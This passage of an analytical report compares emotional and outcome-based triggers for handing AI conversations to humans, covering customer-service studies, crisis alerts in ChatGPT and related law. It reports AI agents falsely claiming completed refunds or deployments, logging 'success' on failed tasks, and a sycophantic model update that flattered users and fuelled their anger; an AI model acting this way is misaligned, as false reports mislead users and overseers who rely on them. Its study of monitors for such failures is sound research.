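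The averages in the table don't adjust for the type of problem. Payment issues made up 58% of emotional escalations but 41% of technical ones, and might offer workers fewer options. This is unlikely to fully explain the lower effort after emotional escalations, because payment issues also made up 54% of workers' own takeovers, where effort was about as high as after technical escalations.

Pay may also have contributed to the difference. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus for requests that only humans could handle, but it paid for the standardised requests by the number of chats, apparently without this bonus. If so, a worker who patiently won back an angry customer would earn no more than one who closed the chat quickly. The same rule applied to every type of escalation, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it gave workers little reason to persist where success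 seemed least likely.

The researchers did not estimate how much of the worse outcome was due to lower effort. A company could test this by offering a randomly chosen group of workers a quality bonus for emotional escalations. If their customers became more satisfied and contacted the company less often, effort would be part of the problem. If the workers tried harder but these outcomes did not improve, late timing or harder cases would be more likely explanations.

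### Angry customers without an AI agent

Human agents don't always do less for angry customers. In *Emotional Load in Service Systems*, Altman (2021) used software to score the emotion in each customer message in 141,654 chats that humans had handled from the start. Agents wrote 4.3% more words in reply to negative messages than to neutral ones. Altman compared messages within the same chat, so differences between agents or between problems don't explain the result.

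The contrast with Alibaba is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues compared different chats. It may have arisen because Altman's agents knew the history of the conversation and had some responsibility for it, while workers at Alibaba had to deal with anger that someone else's answers had caused.

Negative customers also took longer to serve, at 15.7 minutes compared with 11.1 for neutral customers and 7.6 for positive ones. Most of the difference between negative and neutral customers came from the about 3.5 extra exchanges that followed a negative first message, rather than from slower replies. Altman controlled for the type of request and the length of the first message, but negative customers may still have had harder problems.

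An emotional trigger selects the customers who take the most staff time, which raises the threshold. If a call costs $6 for a neutral customer, 42% more time raises the cost to about $8.50. With a possible loss of $30, the threshold rises from 20% to 28%.

*Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) found that negative emotion and long response times reinforce each other. A company that sends many angry customers to a small team could therefore create a cycle in which longer chats slow replies and slower replies produce more anger.

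After a chatbot has failed, however, a very fast reply from a human can backfire. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations. An AI tool that suggested replies helped the agents answer 22% faster. But customers who came from a failed chatbot suspected that a very fast agent was another bot, and their sentiment improved when the agent took longer.

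In the experiment, the tool barely improved customers' sentiment when they complained repeatedly about the same problem, such as recurring delivery failures, even though its suggestions generally made agents' messages more empathetic and informative. The agents could explain the problem better but could not fix it. Some of Alibaba's emotional escalations may have failed for the same reason, in which case neither earlier timing nor greater effort would have helped much.

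### The emotional cost to workers

Workers who take over from an AI system have to answer for decisions they didn't make. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes this among drivers whose passengers blame them for an automated system's decisions. One driver reported that when the estimated arrival time gets later and a passenger gets annoyed, "I apologize like I'm the one who's late." The drivers apologised and calmed passengers to keep the journey bearable, although formal descriptions of their job rarely mentioned this work.

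A company could give all escalations to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner and intervene more willingly. Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists would face one frustrated customer after another, and might become exhausted or lose touch with ordinary service problems. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, because every supervising worker also handled their own chats.

That combination had an unexpected benefit. Supervising workers switched away from their own chats less often than before, and customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher. The gain was small, but these chats made up 94% of the total, so it offset the lower ratings for the agent's chats, and ratings across all chats didn't clearly change. Moving supervision to specialists might lose this benefit.

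AI tools can also affect workers' mood. Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* studied a meal delivery company where agents reported how they felt. AI improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat, but worsened it for those who also worked in other channels. The researchers think the help in chat changed the standard by which these agents judged the rest of their work.

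If workers keep mixed roles, the company can still spread the strain more evenly. Altman proposes sending each new chat to the worker with the lowest workload, measured by both the number of customers and their emotions. Altman estimates that a worker who can handle three neutral messages can handle only 2.5 negative ones in the same time. A worker who has just taken over a furious customer would then receive fewer new chats and have more time for that customer.

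## Studies of task agents: failures that leave the user calm

The frustrated customers that Wang and colleagues studied at Alibaba could see the chat going wrong, but an agent that changes a booking or edits files does most of its work out of the user's sight and then reports the result. If the report is false, the user stays calm until they discover the error, so a trigger based on their emotions can't catch it before then.

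### A refund that never arrived

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated their reservation and sent a $686 refund to their card, although the database contains no such refund. Suppose the customer thanks the agent and leaves, then checks their card statement two weeks later and writes back in anger. An emotional trigger would fire only in this second conversation, when the customer may already have spent the expected money. A check of the database's final state could have caught the error in the first conversation. Before sending the agent's message, the system would look for a $686 refund under that reservation number, find none, and pass the case to a human.

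Advani calls such a case a false success and looked for others in 9,876 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It compares the database at the end of each conversation with the state the task required. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of the tasks. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent claimed in its closing message that it had completed an action and didn't mention any problem. Almost all of these were airline and retail tasks, where about one conversation in ten ended this way. In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated user could check the result independently in those tasks, which may explain the difference, but Advani had data from only one such domain.

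Real users of coding agents face the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of their work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

The team also collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. In one, the agent announced that a software fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy version was the old one and the new one had not started. Even though these users knew about the error, 51% of their 849 messages were neutral and 40% were dissatisfied, according to labels that a language model proposed and the team reviewed. In other sessions, 18% of messages were dissatisfied. One user exposed a miscount simply by asking how six pending tasks had suddenly become fourteen.

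A perfect detector of dissatisfaction would therefore miss most of the messages in these cases. It might still flag at least one message in each case, since users needed 4.3 turns on average to deal with the problem, but only after the user had found the error.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions by looking for objections from the developer, so they could not count faults that developers silently repaired or never noticed. False reports about the agent's own work made up 23% of the breakdowns, and this share grew over time even as breakdowns became less frequent overall. Only 9% of breakdowns had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself.

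### What each outcome trigger can catch

An outcome trigger can catch an error before the user knows about it, but each type checks a different part of the work. The table applies six common triggers to the missing refund.

| Trigger | When it fires | Would it catch the missing refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool errors | The same call to a tool fails, say, three times | Only if the agent tried to pay and got errors |
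| Low predicted success | The estimated chance of success falls below a threshold | Only if the estimate is low enough |
| Policy conflict | The next action would break a company rule or a condition set by the customer | No, if the customer was entitled to the refund |
| Irreversible action | The next action is on a list of those that are hard to undo | No, because the agent never issued the refund |
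| Spending limit | The next payment exceeds a fixed amount | No, for the same reason |
| Final state | The records don't match the agent's report or the state the task required | Yes |

Rules that inspect actions before they happen can't detect an agent's failure to act. Such omissions are common, according to *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use tools such as calendars, notes and email. In 95% of failed runs, changes to these tools were missing, incomplete or in the wrong place.

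**Repeated errors.** *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitor that hands a task to a human when the agent makes the same call with the same parameters three times, or when the task takes unusually long. In Xu's test, agents succeeded in 84% of 517 runs with the monitor and 76% of 512 runs without it. But the monitor handed over only three times, so handoffs can account for very little of the difference.

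Agents also rarely repeat themselves exactly. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and introduced a single fault into most runs. Agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22% of trials, depending on the condition, but seldom with identical parameters. A rule that ignores the parameters would catch more of these loops than one that requires exact repeats, but it would also stop an agent that has good reason to look up three different orders.

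An error count also depends on tools reporting their errors. In Kraishan's study, agents treated explicit tool errors as a problem in 91% of trials, but they did so in only 59% when a tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20–60%. The 59% overstates their ability to spot wrong values, because they also reported problems in 27% of trials without an introduced fault. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference.

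**Predicted success.** In the earlier example, with a $6 call and a $30 loss, an agent should escalate when it estimates less than an 80% chance that it is correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that fine-tuning a model on worked examples of this reasoning led it to make near-optimal choices, even in domains it wasn't trained on.

The estimate can also come from a separate monitor. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in the conversations. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best language model found only 13% at the same flag rate, because models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. The classifier lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks, but Advani recovered most of the loss with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome.

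That comparison used older language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues gave the newer GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and the records of the work. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them with a precision of 79%. When they had it check each claim for the types of error they had seen in other reports, recall rose to 87% and precision to 91%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a language model can be a good monitor if it checks specific claims against the record.

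**Limits on actions.** A spending limit can trigger human review without any prediction. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for shared work, gives an example in which an agent proposes a customer credit above a policy limit and has to ask a human reviewer. The reviewer changes the amount, which now exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer joins the decision. Such a rule is easy to audit, but it doesn't catch wrong refunds below the limit, however many there are.

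To catch irreversible actions, developers usually list the tools that need a check. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. If these actions were spread evenly, reviewing all of them would still mean at least one review in a third of tasks with 50 actions.

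**Final state.** *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate robots, suggests that a second look at the final state would catch many false reports of completion. A fresh model, shown only the last images the agent had received, recognised 70% of the false completion claims by Claude Code and 81% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. Telling agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts they reported as complete only from 88% to 81%.

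### A test of routing in customer service

In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) tested a combination of two of these triggers on retail tasks from tau2-bench. After each customer message, a language model classifies the conversation as simple or complex. It is complex if, for example, the customer wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise, or if cancelling an order now would make a later change impossible. Once a conversation is classified as complex, the agent follows a stricter workflow, in which it can ask the customer about conflicts and must recheck every change to the company's records before making it. The model doesn't call a human, but a company could use the same signal to do so.

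The team first used a language model to identify the 61 of 114 tasks that involved conflict. Each task ran four times and counted as passed if at least three runs succeeded. The table shows how many tasks passed without and with the router. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Simulated customer / agent | Conflict tasks (61) | All tasks (114) | Other tasks (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
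| Gemini 2.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 67 → 74 | 30 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 / ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 96 → 89 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 89 → 93 | 48 → 48 |

The conflict tasks improved in all three setups, but with ChatGPT 5.5 the loss on other tasks was more than twice the gain. The team reports that the router sent only conflict tasks to the stricter workflow, so it's unclear why the others got worse. The team says routine requests dilute the benefit, but dilution can't turn a gain into a loss. The gains may also be slightly inflated, because the team chose the conflict tasks from the same baseline runs it used for comparison, and a run that happened to go badly may have looked more conflicted.

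In the first setup, the router was very precise but missed most of the conflict it was meant to find, activating the stricter workflow in only 29 of the 244 runs of conflict tasks. In most of those 29 runs, the conflict emerged only during the conversation, such as when the agent retrieved an order or the customer changed their mind. A router that read only the opening message would have missed the conflict in those runs too.

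Results from real services are harder to attribute to a trigger. The deployed system that Wu and colleagues describe has fixed handoff rules and limits how often the bot can ask for clarification. Reviewers judged 89.5% of its sessions accurate, compared with 79.0% for the older system. But the new system also changed how the bot finds and selects answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the handoff rules alone.

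### When users interrupt and when agents ask

With a coding agent, the human who steps in is usually the user. Anthropic found that people who had used its agent Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to check less in advance and intervene more during the work, although they may also attempt harder tasks.

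Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with emotion. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which may well have frustrated users. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. A trigger that treated every interruption as frustration would therefore often be wrong. Users also object far more often than they interrupt. Tang and colleagues cite a study of coding sessions in which users interrupted in 5% of interactions but pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns.

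Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted in 7.1%, according to an account of the study by the software company Cosmic. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% it stopped to get approval before acting. Such a pause works like an outcome trigger that the agent applies to itself, and it can come before anything has gone wrong.

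Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its figures also don't include the times when Claude should have asked but didn't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests for such omissions with tasks in which agents discover only as they work that information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. It describes agents that continue confidently with a wrong answer without reporting an error or asking for help.

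### Users who approve of harmful answers

Users can also like an answer that is bad for them, even after reading it in full. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model too sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

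One cause was that OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the change weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, neither the usual evaluations nor small user tests showed a problem, although some experts had expressed concern about the model's style.

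A thumbs-down may be a fairly precise sign of failure, but approval is weak evidence of success. An emotional trigger has the same limitation, because a flattered user seems content even when the chatbot has failed them. If a user becomes furious with a colleague after the chatbot has encouraged them, a trigger designed for customer service could also misclassify that anger as a complaint about the chatbot.

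*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar problem in a much larger range of real conversations. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an AI system will distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In every category of risk, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the rated interactions with moderate or severe risk than of rated interactions overall. The comparison covers only interactions that users chose to rate, and a potential for harm does not prove harm. Still, a company that looked for these conversations only among its unhappy users would miss many of them.

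### Objections to outcome triggers

Outcomes are often easier to judge than emotions. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated and human ratings agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, well above their agreement on empathy and frustration. But success can still be hard to define. When Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task without any fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time, so a run that ends differently from an earlier successful one is not necessarily wrong.

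In an example from *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), an agent correctly found that a customer's SIM card was locked and transferred the case to a human because it couldn't unlock the card itself. The automated judge counted such transfers as successes in some evaluations and failures in others. A company that selected agents by these scores could end up favouring agents that don't hand off problems they can't solve.

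An agent may also misreport the outcome in the field that a trigger reads. Advani examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use personal apps and record "success" or "fail" when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always recorded "success". The other two did so in 76% of the failed tasks for which they recorded a result. A trigger that relied on this field would rarely fire, so triggers need evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as the payment provider's confirmation of a refund.

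That evidence may arrive too late. A refund can take days to confirm, and if an agent emails private data to the wrong person, checking the final state won't undo it. Sometimes only the user can test the result. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a repaired plugin with a simulated connection and assured the user that it should now start normally. The plugin froze when the user tried it immediately afterward.

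### What emotion adds

A complaint can supply the missing evidence in such cases, though often through its content rather than its tone. Another user in the same study reported that they had rebuilt the program, tried it again and found it still broken. A system should act on that report even if the user sounds calm. Emotion is more useful when the user is upset but doesn't explain what went wrong, because it gives the system a reason to ask or to recheck its records.

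A user's emotion can also show how much is at stake. Suppose two customers are each waiting for a $686 refund that is three days late. Their records look identical, but one customer is mildly annoyed and the other is panicking because the rent is due tomorrow. A human could avert a larger loss, *b*, for the second customer, but counting tool errors would not show this difference.

A grieving user can need help even when no task has failed. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a eulogy for her brother. It writes a good one, and she then says she doesn't know how to go on without him. None of the six triggers in the table would fire, because no tool has returned an error, the agent has spent no money, and the eulogy is finished. Requiring an outcome signal before acting on anger can reduce gaming, but applying the same requirement to grief would leave her without help.

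## What companies do with emotional flags, and what the law requires

If an emotional trigger did fire for the woman with the eulogy, the company would have to decide how to respond. It could show her a helpline number, have an employee read the conversation, alert a relative or the police, or only count her as an unhappy user. Companies already do versions of all of these, and they affect the user very differently.

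### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name someone it can alert if they seem to be in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. An automated system looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If the system finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to approach that person first.
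4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but contains no details or transcript of the chat.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* is narrower in that it refers to talk of suicide rather than self-harm, so it is unclear whether the feature covers users who injure themselves without wanting to die. According to the page, the feature isn't available in business or university workspaces and isn't an emergency service. Each account has only one contact, so OpenAI has nobody else to notify if that person is asleep.

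According to the same page, staff review a conversation for this purpose only after the user has received the notice in step 3. This is fair to users, but it means that people the detector wrongly flags also learn that OpenAI may contact a friend. Human review can stop a mistaken message to the friend, but only after the user has seen the notice. Some users may then write less openly, as the section on hidden distress describes.

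Making the feature optional probably improves its precision, because people who expect to need help are more likely to enrol. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users enrol and 1.5% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, ten times OpenAI's estimate for all users. With the detector assumed earlier (90% recall and a 1% false positive rate), 58% of flags would be correct, compared with 12% if everyone enrolled. But 90% of the users in crisis would have no contact to notify.

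Enrolling also takes foresight. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. A person who hides their suicidal thoughts from those close to them may also be reluctant to name a contact who would find out.

### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to that of a child aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the parent can't read the conversations but may receive an alert when an automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a new version for teenagers and added alerts about eating disorders. Teenagers can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then informs the parent, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

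Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports an outside test of these alerts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Testers first posed as four teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, and every conversation contained explicit disclosures. One of the characters, 13-year-old Priya, asked for help to injure herself more severely, then disguised the request as a question about cooking. The institute also counted the alerts during its standard tests, which sent hundreds of prompts from one account over several weeks.

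| Test | Accounts | Conversation | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four personas | More than a dozen, new and free | Under 5 minutes to 60 minutes each | None |
| Standard test before the August launch | One, paid | 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
| Standard test after the launch | One, paid | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

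The result in the last row led to headlines such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Counting by prompt, which gives a recall below 1%, is misleading because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each message. Both long-running accounts eventually produced alerts, but none of the new ones did. The failure on new accounts is the more serious finding, because a teenager's first disclosure may be the one that matters.

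OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. A representative told journalists that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. The delay can therefore explain only part of the result.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of a single one. It suggests that a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get no more protection at a first disclosure than the new accounts did. The conclusion is plausible, but the accounts that produced alerts, unlike the others, were also paid and had been in use for weeks. A direct test would use linked accounts of the same age and type, give half a history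 of homework and half a history of distress, and then send the same disclosure from each.

Not every missing alert was necessarily a mistake. Amara, another of the four personas, is a 14-year-old whose mother has died and who lives with an abusive father. In one of the test messages, the writer said their father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting this parent could endanger the child, so reviewers need someone else to contact, such as a child protection service. Adults who use Trusted Contact can avoid this problem by choosing a safe person.

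In the institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Ash, the mental health chatbot described earlier, instead leaves the next step to the user. A small, specialised service will probably have a higher base rate of crises and fewer flags than ChatGPT, which makes it easier to call people quickly.

### What the published figures establish

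OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent (see the theory section). The institute reports that ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the rate hasn't changed since 2025, about 1.5 million people a week would have such conversations. NPR similarly estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm.

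Given these numbers, it is hard to see how a "small team" could review many of the cases. In the example with 1% enrolment, 10 million of a billion users would have a trusted contact, and the detector would flag about 233,500 of them a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 1,000 full-time reviewers. Either far fewer people have enrolled, or OpenAI's system flags far fewer conversations than the assumed detector. The system may flag fewer because it is more precise or because it misses more people, and OpenAI's descriptions of Trusted Contact include no figures that would show which.

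The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* lists similar gaps for the parental alerts, including how many accounts are linked, how long an alert takes to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one.

Company disclosures are most useful for showing which rules OpenAI has committed to follow. Outsiders can then test some of those commitments, as the institute did with the one-hour target. But a target and a description of human review don't show how long users actually wait or how often reviewers are right.

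OpenAI could fill some of the gaps by publishing the number of flags, the share that reviewers dismiss, and the longest delays as well as the average. Readers still couldn't calculate recall from these figures, because they leave out every crisis the detector missed. To find out whether alerts helped, OpenAI would have to ask users and their contacts what happened afterwards, and those who agreed to answer might be the ones for whom it went well.

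### The word list in Claude Code

Some companies record negative language without alerting a person. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, explains that the company had shipped a file containing the full, readable source alongside the program. Developers soon found a list of words and phrases in the code, including "wtf", "horrible", "so frustrating" and "this sucks".

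The code compares each of the user's messages with this list, using simple pattern matching rather than a language model. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code then appears to log that the user expressed negativity. None of the reports describes a step that calls a human.

The list's purpose is less certain. Alex Kim, the independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the signal doesn't change the model's responses. He described it as a "product health metric" that shows whether users are becoming more or less frustrated from one release to the next. But PC World, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), found nothing in the leak to show why the program looks for these words or what happens to the results. Anthropic didn't respond to Scientific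 American's request for comment. Slashdot's readers suggested other uses without evidence, such as making Claude more soothing towards angry users.

If Kim is right, the list could work well even if, like the keyword list at Telepathy Labs, it catches only 1% of frustrated conversations. If 5% of a million conversations are frustrated, it logs 500 of them. If a bad release doubles the share to 10%, it logs 1,000, and the company can see that something has gone wrong. If the company used the same list to trigger human help, 49,500 of the original 50,000 frustrated users would not get it.

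The metric is reliable only if the list keeps catching about the same share of unhappy messages. An influx of users who write in other languages would lower the count even if users were no happier. The list also produces false matches, such as "wtf! It is working!", an example given by a Slashdot reader.

### Tumbler Ridge

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's staff had reviewed her ChatGPT account the previous June, after the company's system flagged it for violent content. The case shows what can happen after a detector flags an account and a human reviews it, but it isn't evidence about how well emotional triggers work, because the system didn't flag an emotion.

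O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They banned the account but didn't refer it, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

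This decision depended on OpenAI's rule for referrals. More accurate detection wouldn't have changed it, because the system had already flagged the account and staff had read what it flagged. OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. Its reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

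That statement covers only one account, and OpenAI changed the rule after it knew what the user had done. Judging the new rule also requires knowing how many other accounts OpenAI would refer to the police under it. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 users who describe violence without naming a target goes on to attack someone, a rule that refers them all would bring the police to 9,999 people who would not have attacked anyone. Some would be writing fiction, and others would be in distress and might find a police visit frightening.

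The ban had its own weakness, because the suspect had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the police released her name. Closing an account doesn't bring the user any help, and it may only move the conversation somewhere else. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company will also notify a teenager's linked parent when the teenager breaks its rules on violence.

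A rule for distress needs the same detail. It should specify what reviewers do when a user has no trusted contact, when the contact doesn't answer, and when the parent is the source of the danger. Otherwise, reviewers have to improvise, and two users in the same situation may get different responses.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It became law on 13 October 2025. It sets no separate starting date for its main duties, so under California's usual rule they have applied since 1 January 2026.

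An operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

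The law requires the operator to show the user a crisis line number, but not to have a human read the conversation or to notify anyone. This is the least demanding of the possible responses, and it leaves the next step to the person in crisis. An operator can go further, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact.

The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, technical assistance or certain other business purposes. It would therefore not require the refund chatbot from the first section to show a hotline number to the customer who says they see no reason to go on. ChatGPT has too many uses to fit this exception. Whether it counts as a companion chatbot depends on how a court reads the phrase about meeting social needs.

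From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular independent third-party audits and a count of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts. Without that count, the public can't calculate how often detections led to a referral. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis, that the chatbot has more users, or that the detector has become more sensitive.

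The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 restricts the detection of emotion. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which come from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or a voice. The definition covers a system that infers anger from a caller's pitch, but not one that infers it from the words in a typed message.

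| System | California's SB 243 | EU rules on emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot that analyses typed words | Excluded | Don't apply |
| Customer-service line that analyses tone of voice | Excluded | Apply |
| Companion chatbot that analyses typed words | Applies | Don't apply |
| Companion chatbot that analyses tone of voice | Applies | Apply |

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company may still analyse its customers' voices, but it could break the ban if the same software also scores the employee on the call. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. In the text as adopted, this requirement starts on 2 August 2026.

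The distinction between voice and text makes sense as a protection, because people have less control over their tone than over what they write. But the models in the voice tests relied mostly on words, so the distinction leaves out the signal that current models use best. General data protection law still applies to typed messages.

### Privacy and the duty to act

Users may object to emotional flags even when the flags are accurate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is a separate question from how it detects it. A signal collected for one purpose can later be used for another that users neither expect nor agree to. For example, a company could count swear words to compare software releases, then later use the counts to decide which customers get a refund.

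The reply is that a company should act when it knows a user is in danger. Maria Raine, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, said in an interview quoted by eWeek that ChatGPT "knows that he's suicidal with a plan" and still "doesn't do anything". A teacher or doctor who heard the same from a child would be expected to act.

This reply is strongest when the danger is immediate and the company has a helpful way to respond. It doesn't justify keeping a permanent record of every user's mood, and it gives little support to alerts for ordinary frustration, since frustrated users can decide for themselves whether they want a human. It also gives companies a reason not to monitor for danger if their duty to act begins only once they know about it. OpenAI faced questions about Tumbler Ridge partly because it had flagged the account, whereas a company with no detector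 would have had nothing to explain. California's law partly avoids this problem by requiring a protocol in advance.

Consent can resolve some of the conflict, but how much depends on what happens after the flag. Users of Trusted Contact choose their contact and can change their mind at any time. The contact can decline, although OpenAI receives their name and email address before they agree. Teenagers have less control because unlinking their account from a parent's alerts the parent. Asking for a user's consent before referring them to the police would defeat the purpose of the referral.

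Consent also requires that users know the rules, and the chatbot may mislead them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted by Tech Times UK, said that ChatGPT tells teenagers it won't tell anybody about their conversations. A 14-year-old who believes this may tell it something they want to keep from their parents, and then find that OpenAI has sent the parents an alert.
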